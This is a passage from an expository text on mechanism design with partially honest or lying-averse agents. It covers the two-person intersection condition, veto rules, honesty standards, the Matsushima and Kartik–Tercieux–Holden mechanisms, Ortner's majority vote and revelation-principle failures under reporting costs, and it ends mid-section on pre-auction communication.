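With only two people, the designer cannot tell which of two conflicting reports is false. Suppose the right outcome is a in state θ and b in state θ′, and that Alice sends her equilibrium message for θ while Bob sends his for θ′. The mechanism must choose some outcome c. If the true state is θ′, Alice is deviating, so she must not prefer c to b. If the true state is θ, Bob is deviating, so he must not prefer c to a. The *intersection condition* requires that, for every pair of states, there is at least one outcome that Alice likes no better than b in θ′ and Bob likes no better than a in θ.

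Partial honesty removes the need for monotonicity but not for this condition. The energy authority in Maskin's lecture wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, which the monotonicity requirement made impossible. But in each state both Alice and Bob like coal less than the fuel the authority wants, so it can threaten them with coal if their reports conflict. The other requirements of Dutta and Sen's Theorem 3 also hold, so the authority can get the fuel it wants in each state if either Alice or Bob is partially honest.

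Many other aims still cannot be achieved even if both people are partially honest. One is the Pareto rule, which accepts every outcome unless some other outcome is better for both. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing a holiday. Alice ranks the sea first, then a lake, then the hills, and Bob ranks them in the opposite order. The Pareto rule accepts all three, so each must be an equilibrium outcome.

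For the hills to be stable, Alice must be unable to get anything else when Bob sends his message for the hills, because she likes everything else better. For the sea to be stable, Bob must be unable to get anything else when Alice sends her message for the sea. If Alice sends her message for the sea and Bob sends his for the hills, the outcome would have to be both, which is impossible. Honesty cannot help, because both may be reporting their tastes truthfully. The same argument rules out every rule that always accepts both people's favourites.

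Dutta and Sen also proved that if the number of alternatives is even and any strict rankings are possible, no rule that treats the two people alike and the alternatives alike is implementable. Suppose Alice ranks four alternatives 1, 2, 3, 4 and Bob ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1. Swapping the two people and reversing the numbers leaves the situation unchanged, so a rule that accepts 2 must also accept 3, and a rule that accepts 1 must also accept 4. If 3 is an equilibrium outcome, Alice must be able to get only 3 or 4 by changing her strategy, and if 2 is one, Bob must be able to get only 1 or 2. When Alice plays her strategy from the equilibrium for 2 and Bob plays his from the equilibrium for 3, the outcome would have to be in both sets, but they have no member in common. The pair 1 and 4 fails in the same way. With five alternatives, a rule could avoid this problem by accepting only the middle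 one.

A *veto rule* does work. With m alternatives, the designer gives the two people m − 1 vetoes in total, and each person's vetoes remove the alternatives they like least. The rule accepts every remaining alternative unless some other alternative is better for both people. With five alternatives and two vetoes each, at least one always survives.

If Alice has two vetoes, she ranks at least two alternatives below any accepted one. Counting the accepted alternative itself, there are at least three that she likes no better than it. The same is true for Bob, and two sets of three among five alternatives must overlap, so the intersection condition holds. One partially honest person is therefore enough to implement this rule. Without honesty, dictatorship is the only efficient rule that a designer can implement for two people with unrestricted strict rankings.

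The veto rule may accept several alternatives. In a version that always picks one, Alice uses her vetoes first and Bob then uses his on what remains. This version is implementable if both people are partially honest, but not if only one is.

Dutta and Sen conjectured that nothing like the apples-and-loaves mechanism would work for two people, because the designer would have to punish both whenever their reports differ. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden later refuted this with a two-person mechanism.

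### Honesty that is only probable

Theorem 1 assumes that somebody in the group is certain to be partially honest. Dutta and Sen's Theorem 5 weakens this assumption. Everyone is self-interested except one particular person, who is partially honest with some probability ε. The others know who this is but not whether the person is partially honest. For any ε above zero, the same mechanism still implements every rule that satisfies no veto power.

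Suppose there is a 1% chance that Cleo is honest, and the partners plan to say that Ben won the contract when Ann did. If Cleo is honest, she reports "Ann won", which does not affect the split. But Ann can now gain by claiming the whole $90 with a high number. If Cleo has joined the lie, she and Ben still agree, and Ann gets her $20 as before. If Cleo is honest, no two people agree, and Ann wins $90. The attempt costs Ann nothing and gains her 1% of $70 on average, so the lie is no longer an equilibrium. When everyone plans to tell the truth, such an attempt never succeeds, because the other two agree.

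The theorem holds for any ε, however small, but the incentive shrinks as ε does. When ε is 1%, Ann's expected gain is 70 cents, which may not be enough if she would rather not annoy Ben.

People may also know less about one another than in Theorem 1. In *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty* (2021), people know the order in which the options line up, for instance from left to right, but not one another's preferences. The designer knows neither. One partially honest person still makes a very large class of rules implementable.

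### Honesty about some people only

In Dutta and Sen's model, a report counts as truthful only if it is true about everyone's preferences. A real person may feel obliged to tell the truth about only some people. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2016), in *Partially-honest Nash Implementation with Non-connected Honesty Standards*, imagine a government that is considering free trade in some crop. A farmer asked about this may care about reporting other farmers' preferences truthfully, but not those of people outside farming.

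In *Treading a fine line*, Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017) define a person's *honesty standard* as the set of people about whom that person feels bound to be truthful. This set always includes the person themselves. The standards in a group are *non-connected* if no member is in everyone's standard.

Suppose Ann cares only about the truth concerning herself, Ben about the truth concerning all three, and Cleo about the truth concerning herself and Ben. Each person is missing from someone's standard (Ben and Cleo from Ann's, and Ann from Cleo's), so the standards are non-connected, even though Ben's covers everyone. If instead Ann cared about herself and Ben, and Cleo about herself and Ann, while Ben's standard stayed the same, the standards would be connected, because everyone would care about the truth concerning Ann.

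Theorem 1 fails if three things are true:

- The standards are non-connected.
- Any combination of the individual preferences is possible.
- The designer cannot rule out that any given person is the only partially honest one.

Under these conditions, with three or more people, a rule that satisfies no veto power is implementable if and only if it is monotonic. Maskin's theorem gives the same result without any honesty.

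To see why, suppose an outcome is right in state θ and does not fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes to θ′. We can change preferences from θ to θ′ in steps, starting with the people outside Ann's standard. If Ann is the only partially honest person, her old message is as truthful as before by her standard, so neither she nor anyone else has a reason to leave the old equilibrium, and the outcome must still be right. We then change the preferences of the people outside Ben's standard, supposing that he is the only partially honest person, and so on. Since everyone is outside somebody's standard, these steps eventually change everyone's preferences to those in θ′, and the outcome must be right there too.

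The energy authority would run into this problem if Alice and Bob each cared only about telling the truth about themselves. The two states differ only in how Alice ranks coal and nuclear power, so if Bob is the only honest one, he can report either state without lying about himself.

Connected standards help only partly. If everyone cares about the truth about Ann but not about Ben or Cleo, the same steps still apply to Ben and Cleo. The designer avoids the monotonicity requirement only when Ann's preferences change.

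The designer can also create this problem by asking for too little information. Reporting a whole group's preferences is a lot of work, so a designer might arrange n people in a circle and ask each to report the preferences of only q people, themselves and the next q − 1. Even a fully honest person can then tell the truth only about those q people. Lombardi and Yoshihara showed that, for q of at least 2, a rule that satisfies no veto power but not monotonicity is then implementable if and only if at least n − q + 1 people are partially honest. With that many, at least one partially honest person reports on each member of the group.

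In a group of ten, one honest person is enough if everyone reports on all ten. The designer needs six honest people if everyone reports on five people, and nine if everyone reports on two. If no one is honest, the rules that can be implemented with full reports can also be implemented when everyone reports on only two people.

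## Small fines and short reasoning: the mechanisms of Matsushima and of Kartik, Tercieux and Holden

Dutta and Sen's general theorem relies on the integer game, but designers who can fine participants do not need that game. Hitoshi Matsushima found a mechanism in which the fines can be tiny but participants have to reason through many steps. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden later found one that requires only two steps of reasoning but may need a large fine.

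### Forty answers and one more

Matsushima published two short papers on honesty in 2008. *Behavioral aspects of implementation theory* concerns groups whose members all know the state, and *Role of honesty in full implementation* also covers people with private types. Matsushima's earlier *Honesty-Proof Implementation* (2002) details a mechanism of this kind for three people who know the state. Only one of them has to be partially honest, but the designer must know which one.

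Take the three partners again. Ann won the contract, so she should get $50 of the bonus, and Ben and Cleo $20 each. Cleo is the partially honest one. With sums chosen for illustration, the rules are these:

- Each partner answers the question "Who won the contract?" 40 times, on numbered lines. Cleo also answers it on a 41st line.
- The firm's owner draws a number from 1 to 40 and looks at the three answers on that line. If at least two of them agree, they decide the split. If all three differ, everyone gets $30.
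- On each of the 40 lines, a partner who disagrees with two matching answers pays 10 cents.
- Ann or Ben pays $1 for being the first to depart from Cleo's 41st answer. If both depart on the same line and nobody has departed on an earlier one, both pay.

Cleo's 41st answer affects neither the split nor her own fines. It matters only to Ann and Ben, who may have to pay the dollar. She gains nothing by lying, so her preference for honesty leads her to write "Ann won". This is the only step where the mechanism relies on honesty.

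Ben would get $30 more if the split treated him as the winner, but line 1 counts with a probability of only 1/40, so he gains at most 75 cents by lying there. If Ann and Cleo both tell the truth on line 1, they outvote him and his lie costs him 10 cents. If at least one of them lies, telling the truth costs him at most 85 cents (75 cents of expected bonus and 10 cents for being in the minority), but it saves him the dollar because somebody else has departed first. Ben therefore does better by telling the truth whatever the others write, and so does Ann.

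Cleo can work out that Ann and Ben will tell the truth on line 1, so a lie from her there would be outvoted and cost her 10 cents. With line 1 settled, the same reasoning applies to line 2, and so on to line 40. After 81 rounds of deletion (one for Cleo's extra answer and two for each line), only true answers remain, so Ann gets her $50 and nobody pays a fine.

The dollar has to exceed the most that a person can gain on one line plus the 10 cents. In general, if the largest gain from changing the outcome is v, there are K lines and the small fine on each is δ, the fine for departing first must satisfy

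ε > v/K + δ.

The designer can make the fine as small as they like by adding lines. A fine of one cent would take more than 3,000 lines.

The mechanism would fail without Cleo's honesty. If all three wrote "Ben won" on every line, including the 41st, nobody would pay anything, and Ann could not improve her position alone. Matsushima notes that it is enough for Cleo to dislike making truthful people pay, even if she does not care about honesty as such. But if she resents Ann, she can write "Ben won" on the 41st line at no cost to herself.

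### What the long chain asks of people

The mechanism needs very little honesty, but its other assumptions are strong. It assumes expected utility, meaning that people value a 1/40 chance of $30 at 1/40 of what $30 is worth to them. Someone who buys lottery tickets may value that chance at more than the dollar fine, and the argument then fails on line 1.

It also assumes that people follow the chain of reasoning to the end. Suppose Ben and Cleo agree to write "Ben won" on all 40 lines, and Cleo still tells the truth on the 41st. Ben pays $1 and gains $30, and could share the profit with Cleo. In theory the pact unravels, because telling the truth on line 1 loses Ben 75 cents but saves him the $1, leaving him 25 cents better off. Cleo should foresee this, then Ben should foresee what happens on line 2, and so on. But people who trust each other may well prefer keeping the pact for $30 to breaking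 it for an extra 25 cents. In 1992, Glazer and Rosenthal criticised the long chain of reasoning in a similar mechanism by Abreu and Matsushima, which did not rely on honesty.

Matsushima calls the 2008 mechanisms *detail-free* because their rules do not depend on details that a designer seldom knows, such as each person's tastes. The same rules produce whichever alternative the participants regard as socially desirable. In the example, the firm's owner needs to know only that nobody can gain more than $30. Matsushima was especially interested in decisions that should depend on more than the participants' own preferences. For instance, a committee might have to consider people who cannot attend, even though none of its members shares their interests.

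When people have private types, the right outcome must also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that telling the truth is each person's best choice when everyone else does. If this condition holds and everyone is honest, Matsushima's mechanism makes truth-telling the only equilibrium. The condition is necessary because the lying cost may be close to zero. A cost that small can break up a joint lie that the liars have no strong reason to keep up, but it cannot stop someone who gains by lying when everyone else is truthful. The version with lying costs in *Honesty-Proof Implementation* works with only two people, and the designer need not know how likely each combination of types is.

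### People who tell white lies

Matsushima later considered partial honesty a restrictive assumption, because people tell harmless lies for many reasons and a designer can hardly check who never tells them. *Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions* (Matsushima, 2021) therefore allows white lies and assumes only that honest people feel slightly guilty about a lie that brings them money.

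Suppose there are two possible states and everyone knows which is true. The new mechanism asks each person how likely the true state is, and fines them in proportion to the square of the gap between their report and the average of the others' reports. If everyone knows that everyone is selfish, it is an equilibrium for them all to report the same probability, whatever it is, so they could all lie and report 0%.

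Now suppose each person has a 1% chance of being honest, and that people expect the others to report 30% on average. A selfish person reports 30%. An honest person goes slightly higher, say to 31%, because being one point away from the average costs almost nothing and the higher report relieves some guilt. The average is then above 30%, so the expectation was wrong. The same argument rules out every expected average below 100%.

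Matsushima proved a stronger result for three or more people. The designer can get the right outcome in every equilibrium even if everybody is selfish and everybody knows it, as long as this is not *common knowledge*. Common knowledge also requires that everybody know that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The proof therefore needs very little honesty, but it does need people who reason about what others believe about their beliefs and who would adjust a report by a fraction of a point, since the process stops if someone rounds 31% to 30%.

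### Dan decides and Eve checks

Kartik and colleagues' mechanism requires far less reasoning from its participants. In the example of Carol and Dan's field, suppose that only Dan and one witness, Eve, know who owns it. The judge asks both of them. Dan's answer decides who gets the field, and he pays a fine if Eve's answer differs from his. Eve's answer has no other effect.

Suppose that Carol is the owner. Getting the field is worth 10 to Dan, so he values the right outcome at 0 and the wrong one at 10. The fine is 15. Eve does not care who gets the field, but telling the truth is worth 0.01 to her. In each cell, Dan's payoff comes first:

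| | Eve says "Carol" | Eve says "Dan" |
|---|---|---|
| Dan says "Carol" | 0, 0.01 | −15, 0 |
| Dan says "Dan" | −5, 0.01 | 10, 0 |

Eve gets 0.01 more by telling the truth in either row, so the first round of deletion removes her lie. Only the left column remains, where Dan gets 0 for the truth and −5 for the lie, so the second round removes his lie. Carol gets her field, and Dan pays nothing. If Eve did care who got the field, her two payoffs within each row would change by the same amount, so the result would be the same.

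Without the 0.01, Eve is indifferent in both rows, and no message is strictly dominated. If both say "Dan", Dan gets 10 and would get −15 by switching, while Eve gets 0 either way. This unwanted outcome is therefore an equilibrium again, and it is the equilibrium Dan likes best.

The fine must exceed what Dan gains from the wrong outcome, but the judge needs to know little else. If Eve and Dan are both partially honest, the judge can give either of them the deciding role. Dan only has to believe that Eve will not choose a message that is worse for her in every case. He doesn't need to consider what she believes about him.

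The mechanism is vulnerable because Eve's lying cost is only 0.01. Dan gains 10 from a joint lie, so he can easily offer her 0.02 to take part. Sympathy could have the same effect. If Eve expects Dan to lie, she knows that her telling the truth will cost him 15, and she will lie to protect him if she cares about his losses even 1/1,000 as much as about her own. The judge would be much safer with a witness whose lying cost was 5.

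### Separable punishment

Kartik and colleagues extend the example to any situation in which the designer can punish one person without affecting another. They call this condition *separable punishment*. It requires a person i who decides, a different person j who checks, and for every state θ′ a punishment outcome x(θ′), such that for all states θ and θ′

uⱼ(x(θ′), θ) = uⱼ(f(θ′), θ) and uᵢ(x(θ′), θ) < uᵢ(f(θ), θ).

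Whatever the true state θ, the checker likes x(θ′) exactly as much as f(θ′), and the decider likes x(θ′) less than the right outcome f(θ). In the court, x(θ′) gives the field to the person Dan named and fines Dan 15.

In Theorem 1, Kartik, Tercieux and Holden show that if separable punishment holds and the checker has a preference for honesty, a designer can implement any social choice function in two rounds of deleting strictly dominated messages. Both people report the state. If they agree, the outcome is f of the decider's report, and otherwise it is x of the decider's report. The checker's report cannot change the outcome in a way that matters to them, so their preference for honesty leads them to tell the truth. If the true state is θ, the decider then gets f(θ) by telling the truth and a worse outcome, x(θ′), by reporting a false state θ′.

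The checker's preference for honesty can be even weaker than the one in Dutta and Sen. The checker has to prefer honesty only when their choice of message could not make them better or worse off, whatever the others do. The checker also need not report the whole state. If a checker feels bound to tell the truth only about their own preferences, the designer can ask about those alone, provided they differ from state to state.

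Two common settings satisfy the condition:

- **Quasi-linear payoffs.** Each person's payoff is vᵢ(b, θ) − tᵢ, where b is the decision and tᵢ is what they pay. If vᵢ always lies between −C and C, and the right outcomes involve no payments, any fine above 2C on the decider is enough, because no two decisions can differ by more than 2C in value to them.
- **An exchange economy.** The designer takes away the decider's whole share and leaves everyone else's alone. This works if the decider always gets something in the right outcome.

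In the division of apples and loaves, Ann's report could decide the shares and Ben's could check it. If their reports differ, Ann gets nothing, while Ben and Cleo keep the shares that go with Ann's report. This mechanism needs only Ben to be partially honest, whereas Dutta and Sen's needed all three to be. It also works for a public park, which Dutta and Sen's separability condition excludes, because the designer can fine Ann without changing the park for Ben.

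The mechanism avoids the difficulty that Dutta and Sen described with two people, because only the decider pays a fine when the reports differ. Cancelling a sale would not work as the punishment, because it would hurt both the buyer and the seller and so give the checker a stake in the answer.

The result matters for contracts. Many economists have explained why contracts are incomplete by assuming that buyer and seller can both see a good's quality but cannot prove it to a court. Maskin and Tirole answered that a mechanism could get both to reveal it. Aghion and colleagues replied that the mechanism fails if the two are even slightly unsure of what the other knows. In an earlier version of their paper, Kartik and colleagues argue that a small preference for honesty revives Maskin and Tirole's objection whenever the court can punish one party separately. The case for large fines must also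 hold up in laboratory experiments, where people sometimes respond to them with anger.

### How sure Dan has to be

The mechanism that Aghion and colleagues criticised works in several stages, and people stay honest because of how they expect others to react to a challenge. If everyone behaves as intended, nobody makes a challenge, so an actual challenge is a surprise. Even someone who was 99.9% sure of the facts may then conclude that the challenger saw something they missed, and react quite differently than expected.

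In the court with Dan and Eve, both report at the same time, so nobody has to interpret a surprise. Each true report beats the lie by a fixed margin, which small doubts reduce slightly but don't reverse. Suppose Dan thinks Eve will tell the truth with probability p. The truth gives him −15(1 − p) on average and the lie gives him 10 − 15p, so the truth is better by 30p − 25. The margin is 5 if he is certain that Eve will tell the truth and 4.7 if he is 99% sure.

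The margin does run out if the doubt is large enough. Dan tells the truth only if p is more than 25/30, or 5/6. With a gain g from the wrong outcome and a fine t, the condition is

p > (t + g) / (2t) = 1/2 + g/(2t).

| Fine | Dan must expect the truth from Eve with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 15 | 83% |
| 30 | 67% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 50.5% |

A larger fine lowers the threshold, but never below one half, because when the fine is large Dan cares only about matching Eve's answer. Large fines also fall on honest people. If Eve is wrong one time in ten and the fine is 1,000, a truthful Dan expects to lose 100, ten times what the field is worth to him.

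Whether one half is a serious obstacle depends on what Eve does when she is not honest. If she then sides with Dan, he can expect the truth only as often as she is honest, so the threshold applies directly to the share h of honest witnesses. If she doesn't care and answers at random, half of those answers are true, so p is (1 + h)/2 and the condition becomes h > g/t. In the Zurich die-rolling experiment, at most 39% of students were honest when a lie would have paid. If 39% of witnesses were honest and the rest answered at random, a fine above 26 would be enough. The share of honest witnesses may well be higher, since Eve gains nothing by lying.

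We can treat honest mistakes in the same way. Suppose Carol and Dan are equally likely to own the field, and Dan and Eve each independently get the facts right 95% of the time. Eve's honest answer then matches what Dan believes with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and a fine of 15 is enough to keep Dan honest. If each is right only 90% of the time, the probability falls to 82%, just below the threshold for that fine, and Dan does better by claiming the field even when he thinks it is Carol's. Raising the fine to 20 would lower the threshold to 75%, so Dan would again answer honestly.

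Mechanisms based on weak dominance lack this margin. Kartik and colleagues show that if such a mechanism achieves an aim that violates a condition close to monotonicity, then in at least one state telling the truth is not the only best reply to others who tell the truth. In that state, a person who has worked out the solution and expects everyone else to follow it has no clear reason to follow it too. A slight preference for honesty does not generally repair these mechanisms, because it works only where the rules make the checker indifferent.

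### A majority vote among five

A judge who cannot impose fines might return to the majority vote, though even with fines it would not always work. In the earlier version of their paper, Kartik and colleagues describe a vote among three partially honest people who all pay a large fine if their answers all differ. Suppose Carol owns the field, but Dan and a third neighbour, Fay, also claim it, and the witnesses don't mind which of those two gets it. One witness always says "Dan", and each of the others tosses a coin to choose between "Dan" and "Fay". A witness who switches to "Carol" has a one-half chance of causing the fine, so all three keep lying.

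In *Direct Implementation with Minimally Honest Individuals*, Ortner (2015) showed that a plain majority vote can implement any social choice function if there are at least five people and all are partially honest. If more than half report the same state, the outcome is the one the social choice function assigns to that state. Otherwise it is some fixed outcome, which need not be a punishment. No one pays a fine, and the designer needs to know nothing about anyone's preferences. But Nash equilibrium is not strict enough for this result, so Ortner uses two refinements of it.

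Suppose Carol owns the field and three of the five witnesses are Dan's friends. The friends write "Dan" and the other two write "Carol". This is a Nash equilibrium even if the witnesses are partially honest, because each friend's vote is decisive, so none of them wants to switch.

The first refinement, *fault tolerance*, requires that each person's message remain their best choice even if any one of the others does something unexpected. If one of the two impartial witnesses wrote "Dan" by mistake, Dan would have four votes, and no friend's vote would be decisive. Each friend would then prefer the truth, so the lie fails the test. Unanimous truth passes because one stray vote leaves four for Carol, so no other witness can change the result alone. Three or four witnesses would be too few. With three, for example, one stray vote makes the other two decisive, so a friend of Dan's would join the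 stray voter.

In the other refinement, *stochastic stability*, the same five people vote repeatedly. From time to time each person reconsiders and chooses the best reply to the last vote, and occasionally someone makes a mistake. One mistake can turn the three-to-two lie into a four-to-one vote, from which everyone may move to the truth. Leaving the truth takes at least two mistakes, so if mistakes are rare, the group spends nearly all its time telling the truth. The wait before the group first tells the truth does not grow disproportionately with its size, because one mistake is always enough.

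A judge should be cautious about Ortner's result because it holds even if all five witnesses are Dan's friends. Three friends who trust one another to write "Dan" can get him the field. Fault tolerance rules out this plan because a stray vote, however unlikely, could make one of their lies unnecessary. But a friend who weighed a small dislike of pointless lies against a good chance of helping Dan would still lie. The long-run argument is more natural, but it assumes that nobody makes an agreement between votes and that the same case is heard many times, which is rare in court.

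### Experts with a hidden stake

Pei and Strulovici (2024), in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, look for a mechanism that still works when a few participants have unexpected preferences. They exclude payoffs that depend on the messages, so honesty plays no part. In their example, the head of a company wants to sign a contract only if it is legally sound, and hires two experts, for whom reading it is costly.

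The obvious mechanism pays both experts if their reports match. If the reports differ, it pays neither and decides by coin toss whether the contract is signed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first expert has a large private stake in getting the contract signed, and so always reports "sound". In some circumstances the second expert, who has only partial information about this, thinks it 50.25% likely that the first is biased. The second then also reports "sound" to match, without reading the contract. The first expert, even when unbiased, may think it slightly more likely than not that the second is in that position, and do the same. This reasoning repeats until both experts report "sound" in all circumstances, whatever the contract says. It happens however small the original chance of bias is.

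When the contract is more likely to be flawed than sound, Pei and Strulovici's remedy gives each expert three possible messages. An expert can say that the contract is flawed (the status quo message), that they are confident it is sound, or that they are biased and want it signed. The company signs unless at least one expert sends the status quo message. Both experts get the largest bonus if both claim confidence, a smaller bonus if neither does, and nothing if only one does. Confessing bias leads to the same decision as claiming confidence, so a stake in signing gives an expert no reason to prefer the false claim.

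This guarantees only that some equilibrium nearly always gives the right decision. Pei and Strulovici proved that even approximate full implementation is impossible if the experts' preferences do not depend on whether the contract is sound. Every mechanism with finitely many messages then has an equilibrium in which nobody reads the contract.

They justify leaving honesty out by arguing that the experts report in private and so have no reason to care which message they send. The die-rolling experiments cast doubt on that argument, because people gave up money to avoid lying even though nobody else could see the roll. If even one person cares about honesty, doubts spread much less. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody has bribed Eve, and that otherwise she tells the truth whatever she believes about Dan. Dan's doubts then cannot affect her report. He lies only when he thinks the chance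 of a bribe is above 1/6. His beliefs must average 1%, so he can be that suspicious at most 6% of the time.

That bound assumes that Eve already knows who owns the field. If she had to spend an afternoon at the land registry to find out, a preference for honesty worth 0.01 would not be enough to make her go, and she would guess.

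## When lying is costly, the choice of messages matters

The mechanisms described so far use honesty to eliminate unwanted equilibria. A cost of lying also changes which outcomes a designer can achieve in any equilibrium at all, because it breaks the revelation principle, which economists rely on when they search for a good mechanism.

### The revelation principle and its proof

According to the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which truth-telling is an equilibrium and every combination of types leads to the same outcome as in the original equilibrium. Whitmeyer traces the standard version to Dasgupta and colleagues (1979) and Myerson (1982).

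The proof is short if people care only about outcomes. Suppose that in the original mechanism person i sends the message σᵢ(θᵢ) when their type is θᵢ, and that g turns the messages into an outcome. The designer now asks for types instead and works out the messages on everyone's behalf:

f(θ) = g(σ₁(θ₁), …, σₙ(θₙ)).

Suppose the others tell the truth. If person i claims to be type θᵢ′, they get what the message σᵢ(θᵢ′) would have got them in the original mechanism. They could have sent that message there and would not have gained from it, so they do not gain from the false claim either.

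This is why theorists could treat the set of messages as arbitrary. Whatever a designer can achieve in some equilibrium with bids, numbers or neutral labels, they can also achieve by asking people for their types.

The argument fails when messages have costs of their own. In the original mechanism, someone who imitates type θ′ bears the cost of sending σ(θ′), but in the direct mechanism they bear the cost of claiming to be θ′, which may be much smaller.

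### A prize that one type must lie to win

Kephart and Conitzer (2016), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Reporting Costs*, hold everyone else's reports fixed and study a person of type θ who incurs a cost c(θ, m) to report type m, where c(θ, θ) = 0. The standard theory is the case where every cost is zero. In *partial verification*, which Green and Laffont studied in 1986, every cost is either zero or infinite, so each false report is either free or impossible. For instance, a customer in an online market may be able to pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, considers effort and expense, such as the price of a fake driving licence, but the mathematics is the same if the cost is guilt.

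Suppose a prize is worth 2 to everybody, and the designer wants types B and C to get it but not type A. It costs type A 1 to claim to be type B and 3 to claim to be type C. It costs type B 1 to claim to be type C. Understating one's type costs nothing.

In a truthful mechanism, B and C must get the prize when they report their own types. But then an A can claim to be a B and get 2 − 1 = 1 instead of the 0 they get for telling the truth, so no truthful mechanism works.

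Now suppose the designer gives the prize only to people who report C:

| True type | Reports A | Reports B | Reports C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Type A does best by telling the truth and gets no prize. Type B does best by claiming to be C, type C does best by telling the truth, and both get the prize. Each type has a single best report, so there is no unwanted equilibrium. If we convert this into a direct mechanism using the construction in the proof, B no longer bears the lying cost of 1, but A's cost of getting the prize drops from 3 to 1.

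In Kephart's version, a buyer wants crates of fresh or decent produce but not rotten produce, and the seller can dye the produce to make it look better. The buyer does best to accept only crates that look fresh. The seller then dyes the decent produce to look fresh and leaves the rotten produce undyed.

### Which costs leave the principle intact

Kephart and Conitzer worked out exactly when a designer can ignore untruthful mechanisms, whatever people want and whatever the designer's aim. The answer depends on whether the designer can use payments. If payments can change but each type must end up with the same payoff as before, the principle holds when, for all types a and b and every report x,

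c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x).

This is the triangle inequality, which requires that going directly from a to x cost no more than going from a to b and then from b to x. The prize example violates it, because 3 is more than 1 + 1. If payoffs may change too, the inequality is needed only where b could in turn pass for a, directly or through a chain of possible lies.

Without payments, the condition is much stricter. If b can pass for x at any finite cost, then passing for b must cost a at least as much as passing for x. In partial verification, this means that if a can pass for b and b can pass for x, then a can pass for x. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) extends the conditions to messages that do not correspond to types.

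In the models of lying aversion from the die-rolling experiments, if each person has a fixed cost for any lie, both conditions hold and so does the principle. If the cost is k(m − θ)², a lie of two steps costs 4k and two lies of one step cost 2k in total, so the principle fails even with payments. The experiments suggest that the size of a lie matters to at least some people, so a designer cannot rely on the principle. Kephart and Conitzer's costs also leave out the wish to look honest, and how honest a person looks depends on what other people report.

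Payments can restore truthful reporting in the prize example. If winners pay a fee of 1.2, an A who claims to be a B loses 0.2, while B and C can each tell the truth and gain 0.8. This works because everyone values the prize equally. Suppose instead that the prize is worth 2.5 to an A and 1.2 to a B. To deter A from lying, people who report B must pay at least 1.5 more than people who report A. But a B would then rather report A, so no payments can make the truthful mechanism work. Giving the prize to those who report C still works, because an A would lose 0.5 by claiming to be a C, while a B would gain 0.2.

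### The search for a mechanism becomes hard

When the revelation principle holds, a designer with a given aim needs to check only one kind of mechanism. They ask agents to report their types, assign each type its intended outcome, and see whether payments can stop anyone from wanting to lie. When the principle fails, they must also decide which message each type should send. There are 27 ways to do this with three types and three messages, and about 10²⁶ with twenty of each.

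No known shortcut always avoids this search. Kephart and Conitzer (2015), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, classified sixteen versions of the problem, drawing partly on earlier work by Auletta and colleagues. Eleven are NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would prove that P equals NP. In the five easy versions, every type must get a different outcome and the designer can work out each type's final payoff in advance. Kephart also showed that checking whether the principle holds for one particular aim is just as hard.

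A designer can restore the principle in a formal sense by first having people state their type in a message that costs nothing, then telling them which costly message to send. In the prize example, a person who says "B" is told to claim to be a C. But this does not help find the mechanism, because the designer still has to know which instruction to give each type.

### Labels, questions and harder questions

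If the messages in the prize example were neutral labels, all three types would choose whichever label won the prize, because they all want it and don't otherwise care which label they choose. So no mechanism with neutral labels can separate them, but a concrete question can.

In theory, a designer who replaces labels with a question about types loses nothing. If the labels have an equilibrium with the right outcomes, then by the revelation principle nobody would gain by lying in the direct mechanism even if lies were free. A cost of lying only makes false reports less attractive. (The truthful equilibrium may still have unwanted ones beside it.)

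The designer's choice of question also matters. "Are you at least a B?" is the natural one, but an A would lie and say yes, losing 1 from the lie and gaining 2. "Are you a C?" gives the right result, because saying yes is now too big a lie for an A but still a small enough one for a B.

This mechanism depends on every B being willing to lie, but people differ widely in how much they will give up to avoid lying. A B who feels enough guilt to put the cost of the lie at 2.5 would answer truthfully and go without the prize, while a less scrupulous B would lie and get it. An A who does not mind lying would get it too. The mechanism therefore works better when the cost of lying is similar for everyone of a given type, as with the price of dye, than when the cost comes from guilt.

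### Raising the bar or drawing lots

Even when the harder question works, someone bears the cost of lying, and the designer may care about that. In *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, Li and Qiu (2026) studied a designer who wants to give a limited number of items to the most deserving people but also cares about people's welfare. Each person has a true score and can inflate it at a cost proportional to the exaggeration.

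For example, suppose an item is worth 1, inflating a score costs 0.1 per point, and the designer wants everyone with a true score above 50 to get an item. If the bar is at 50, everyone above 40 will clear it. The designer can instead put the bar at 60, so that people with true scores between 50 and 60 inflate them to 60 and people below 50 don't bother. The right people get the items, but those who inflate their scores waste, on average, half of the item's value.

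A lottery avoids the waste if the chance of getting an item rises steadily from 0 at a score of 45 to 1 at a score of 55. Each extra point then adds 0.1 to a person's chance and costs 0.1, so nobody gains by inflating their score. But a quarter of the people with scores between 45 and 55 get the wrong result.

Li and Qiu found that the best mechanism combines these approaches. For some ranges of scores, the designer can rank people strictly without tempting anyone to exaggerate. Elsewhere, the designer either randomises just enough to remove the temptation or ranks people strictly and lets them exaggerate. Allowing only a small amount of exaggeration is never best. When there are many applicants and enough items for a sizeable share of them, the lottery covers people near the cut-off. When there is only one item, the best mechanism comes to resemble a contest won by the highest score, but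 a lottery among the very highest types still prevents a lot of wasted effort.

### A seller who cannot promise to ignore the truth

In all of these mechanisms, the designer commits to a rule in advance. Without that commitment, a small cost of lying can hurt the designer. Yan (2026), in *Pre-auction strategic communication*, considered a seller who can auction an item or accept an outside offer, which lapses if the auction goes ahead. Before the seller decides, the bidders privately send messages about how much the item is worth to them. The seller does not commit to how these messages will affect the decision.

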